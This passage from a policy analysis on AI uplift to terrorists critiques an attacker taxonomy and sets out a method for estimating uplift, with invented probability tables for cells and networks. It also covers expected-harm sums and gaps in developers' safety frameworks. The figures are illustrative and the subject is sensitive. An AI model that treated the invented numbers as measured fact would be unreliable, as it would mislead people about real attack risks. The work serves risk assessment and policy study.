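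Neither profile fully matches Zhang's own definitions. The student has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots, yet Zhang puts him in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but he puts them in a tier for attackers who own and control theirs. These errors suggest that the tiers are harder to apply than they look. They also support his case for explicit profiles, since nobody could have found the errors if he had written only "moderately capable".

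The organisational tiers are less useful for studying small attackers. They put a lone individual and a cell of four in the same tier, although members of a cell can share the work and check a model's answers, and any of them may expose the plot. The tiers also tie structure to size, so that only groups of at least 12 are classed as having defined roles, although a three-person cell with its own engineer already has them.

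Zhang says that he drew on Borum and colleagues' scale of direction, but no tier in his taxonomy records remote coaching, in which someone outside the attack advises the attacker or chooses his target. Nicky Reilly, who got advice online on making a bomb, would be in the same tier as someone who had only watched videos. Counting his adviser as a second person would not help, because two people are still "siloed" in the taxonomy. A seventh attribute for outside contacts and direction would fix this, and Zhang designed the taxonomy so that others could add attributes.

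The taxonomy also doesn't specify how AI changes an attacker's position. A novice with a capable model might perform at the next tier of domain knowledge, or might only sound as if he did. Zhang leaves this open because his profiles are meant for designing the tests that would measure it. Until those tests exist, anyone writing a threat model has to choose a number for the effect without them.

### A procedure for connected attackers

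The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence on trials, tests and recorded cases, not an established standard.

1. Describe the attackers as they would be without AI, including their skills, equipment, money, time and contacts.
2. Divide the attack into steps, and find the steps at which they would probably fail.
3. State what access to AI they have. This includes the model, its safeguards, their budget and, for a private copy, whether they have a computer that can run it.
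4. Raise the chance of completing a step only where there is evidence from similar people doing a similar task.
5. For things that people can copy, such as files, guides and altered models, assume that the attackers have the best version available in their network. For things that people can't copy, such as manual skill, equipment and money, assume only what the attackers have themselves.

The fourth step is to avoid applying a result for one kind of attacker to all the others. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that mid-2025 models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. This ratio is reasonable for a novice with similar equipment attempting similar work, but not for an experienced engineer or a novice who has to find the equipment first. Where no trial fits, the analyst can leave the attacker's chance of success unchanged, then repeat the calculation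 with a plausible improvement to see how much the answer changes.

The last step matters most for loose networks, because a movement's best programmer can give the same file to 50 cells without joining any of them, whereas a bomb-maker's manual skill can't be shared this way. Google DeepMind's policy shows what can go wrong without this distinction. According to Zhang, the policy is based on the argument that the actors likely to gain most from AI help with chemical and biological weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing a model's weights. This is probably true of each actor separately, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, making them available to the less capable actors. The argument therefore holds only if thieves keep the weights to themselves, as a state might.

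Assuming that attackers have the network's best files can also overstate what they have. The person with the best version has to be willing to share it, and the recipients have to recognise it among worse ones. Boko Haram's lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the AI tools that their commanders had, so access did not spread freely even within one organisation. Any evidence about what circulates in a network should replace the assumption.

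Human advice spreads less easily than a file but more easily than a manual skill. A coach can help people far away, but only a few at a time, and every conversation might expose the plot. An analyst should therefore include a coach in the threat model only for attackers who seem to have one, whereas a chatbot can coach everyone who has access to it.

### A three-person cell in an online network

Suppose a cell of three people in an online network of 200 is preparing an attack with five steps. Without AI or help from the network, they would most likely fail at writing the software or doing the manual work. One member outside the cell is a good programmer and shares software with anyone who wants it. Another circulates an altered open-weight model that the cell's computer can run. The table uses invented numbers to show the cell's chance of completing each step in four situations.

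| Step | Cell alone, no AI | Cell alone, with AI | With network's files, no AI | With network's files and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Software | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Obtaining equipment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manual work | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Carrying out the attack | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole attack | 1.3% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The baseline has to include everything the network would provide without AI. The programmer would share his software either way, so the uplift from AI is the difference between the last two columns, or 2.1 percentage points. Comparing the last column with the first gives 4.6 points, which wrongly attributes the programmer's help to AI.

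For a cell with no network, AI raises the chance of success by only 1.7 percentage points, but it multiplies that chance by 2.3, compared with 1.6 for a cell with a network. Whether AI substitutes for the network therefore again depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

A more serious mistake would be to give the cell the network's best level at every step. Suppose someone among the 200 has a 0.9 chance of obtaining the equipment and a 0.9 chance of doing the manual work. Using those figures for the cell would raise its estimated chance of success to 32%, more than five times the correct figure. That person is not in the cell and may not know about the plot. If he joined, the higher figures would be justified, but the cell would then have four members, any of whom might be an informant.

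The result depends heavily on the manual work, and no trial evidence on that step applies to the cell. If AI made success at that step 1.4 times as likely, as in the laboratory trial, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise from 5.9% to 8.2%. A human coach who raised the chance of success at the same step from 0.3 to 0.5, but had a 15% chance of exposing the plot, would raise the overall chance to 8.3%. An analyst who can fund only one new study should probably test whether AI helps with manual work, because further evidence on planning would change the estimate much less.

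### Adding up over kinds of attacker

A single cell's chance of success does not show how much harm to expect from everyone like it. For that, an analyst can apply Murray and colleagues' four factors to each tier of attacker and add the results:

expected harm per year = sum over tiers of (actors × attempt rate × success rate × harm per success)

The attempt rate is the average number of attacks that each actor in the tier attempts in a year.

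In an invented example, 1,000 individuals each have a 2% chance of attempting an attack in a given year and a 5% chance of succeeding if they do. Another 20 groups each have a 20% chance of attempting an attack and a 25% chance of succeeding. Each tier averages one successful attack a year (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 and 20 × 0.2 × 0.25).

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 5% | 25% |
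| Success rate with AI | 10% | 30% |
| Extra successes a year | 1 | 0.2 |
| Extra harm, if all successes do equal damage | 1 | 0.2 |
| Extra harm, if a group's success does ten times the damage | 1 | 2 |

AI adds five percentage points to both success rates, but the individuals make 20 attempts a year between them and the groups make only four. The individuals therefore account for most of the extra attacks, and for most of the extra harm unless a successful group attack does more than five times as much damage as an individual's.

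In Phillips's data, the average group attack was only about twice as deadly as the average lone attack, and in the United States lone attackers were generally deadlier. These averages include failed attacks, so they do not directly measure harm per success. They still suggest that the fivefold ratio is unsafe to assume for ordinary terrorism, though it is more plausible for attacks that only a well-equipped group can attempt.

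The same formula can compare a small improvement for many people with a large improvement for a few. Suppose that AI left 990 of the individuals unchanged but gave the other ten a group's success rate and tenfold damage. The expected harm from those ten would rise from 0.01 to 0.5 units a year (10 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 10). That increase is almost half of what doubling the success rate of all 1,000 would add. A trial that reported only the average improvement might miss such a change, particularly if it recruited fewer than 100 people.

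AI can also change attempt rates. If conversations with chatbots doubled the individuals' attempt rate to 4%, this would add one success a year, the same as doubling their success rate. Safeguards against technical help would do little to prevent this increase, because these attackers would be no more skilled than before.

### False precision

None of the inputs to these calculations is well known, and multiplying them can make the result look more precise than it is. Suppose there are between 300 and 3,000 individuals, between 1% and 4% of them make an attempt each year, and between 2% and 10% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is then between 0.06 and 12 a year, a 200-fold range. The extremes are unlikely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but even a much narrower range would be too wide for setting a precise limit.

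Consulting experts does not remove this problem. In Murray and colleagues' study, experts varied widely in how confident they were in their estimates. They also disagreed more about uplift when asked to imagine AI that could solve harder tasks, which are the cases that matter most for future models. Language models used in place of experts gave narrower ranges than people did, so relying on them may hide the uncertainty.

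Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one policy uses "significant" and another uses "material". Some conclusions also hold despite large errors in the inputs. Doubling the individuals' success rate doubles the harm they do, whether there are 300 of them or 3,000. The comparison between individuals and groups is less robust, because it reverses if the damage ratio is above five rather than below. A useful threat model would show which conclusions hold across the whole range of inputs and give the total only as a range.

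### Attackers who succeed or fail together

The formula gives the average number of successes, but the same average can be much more dangerous if a loose network links the attackers' chances of success. The 1,000 individuals in the example make about 20 attempts a year. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of five or more successes in one year is about 0.3%.

Now suppose the attackers share files. In nine years out of ten the files are poor and 2% of attempts succeed. In the tenth year someone circulates a good one and 32% succeed. The average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of five or more successes in a year is now about 8%, around 30 times higher. That many could easily overwhelm emergency services that had prepared for one successful attack a year.

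Attackers who rely on the same files or the same hosted model can also fail together, even without a common command. An error in a popular guide would affect everyone who followed it, and when a provider blocks a method of getting past a hosted model's safeguards, the method stops working for all users. A threat model for a loose network should therefore include a bad year as well as an average one.

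### Attacks below the catastrophic threshold

Developers' main safety policies are meant for catastrophes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. An increase in ordinary stabbings and bombings would probably not qualify, because such attacks are not new and no single one is severe enough.

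*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that none of the main frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as possible users of weapons it already covers. Government testing has a similar gap. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that CAISI's agreements with the major American laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A knife attack falls under none of these, but according to the paper, people merely assume that terrorist misuse will fall under one of them.

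Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do all prohibit terrorism in their usage policies, as Heath points out. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 includes extremism among its tests for disallowed content, and Anthropic included it in adversarial tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But none of the three has stated a level of terrorist uplift at which it would delay a release or add safeguards. Heath has a professional interest in this kind of work, because he runs a company that helps turn test results into policy and also consults for OpenAI and Anthropic as a tester, though anyone can check his account by reading the frameworks.

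*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 framework, offers a reasonable defence of concentrating on catastrophes. It argues that small-scale misuse of a hosted model will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does. The company could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for hosted models, but it depends on how quickly people notice. Former members said that Boko Haram began using AI in 2023, but Juelich's study of it appeared only in 2026. The defence does not work for open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. It also treats small attacks only as warnings of larger ones, although they harm people too.

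In an opinion article for Homeland Security News Wire, Juelich accepts that the recorded cases have not reached the catastrophic level that worries many AI safety experts. But she argues that small gains add up. One example is fighters using AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. Advice on motorcycle jumps would not meet any reasonable threshold for a catastrophic capability, so it would never count under a policy that requires each capability to be assessed separately.

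Developers could add a second threshold based on expected harm per year, and Murray and colleagues suggest that regulators use measures of this kind. In the example with 1,000 individuals, this measure would include the one extra successful attack a year, or ten in a decade, even if no single attack was large. The threshold would be much harder to apply than one based on what a model can do, because a company can test its own model but can't observe how many people attempt attacks or how often they succeed.

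Heath proposes a system for AI companies, online platforms and governments to pool what they know about terrorist misuse, which might supply some of the missing figures. A proposed American law, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require yearly government assessments for six years but would not oblige developers to test or change their models.
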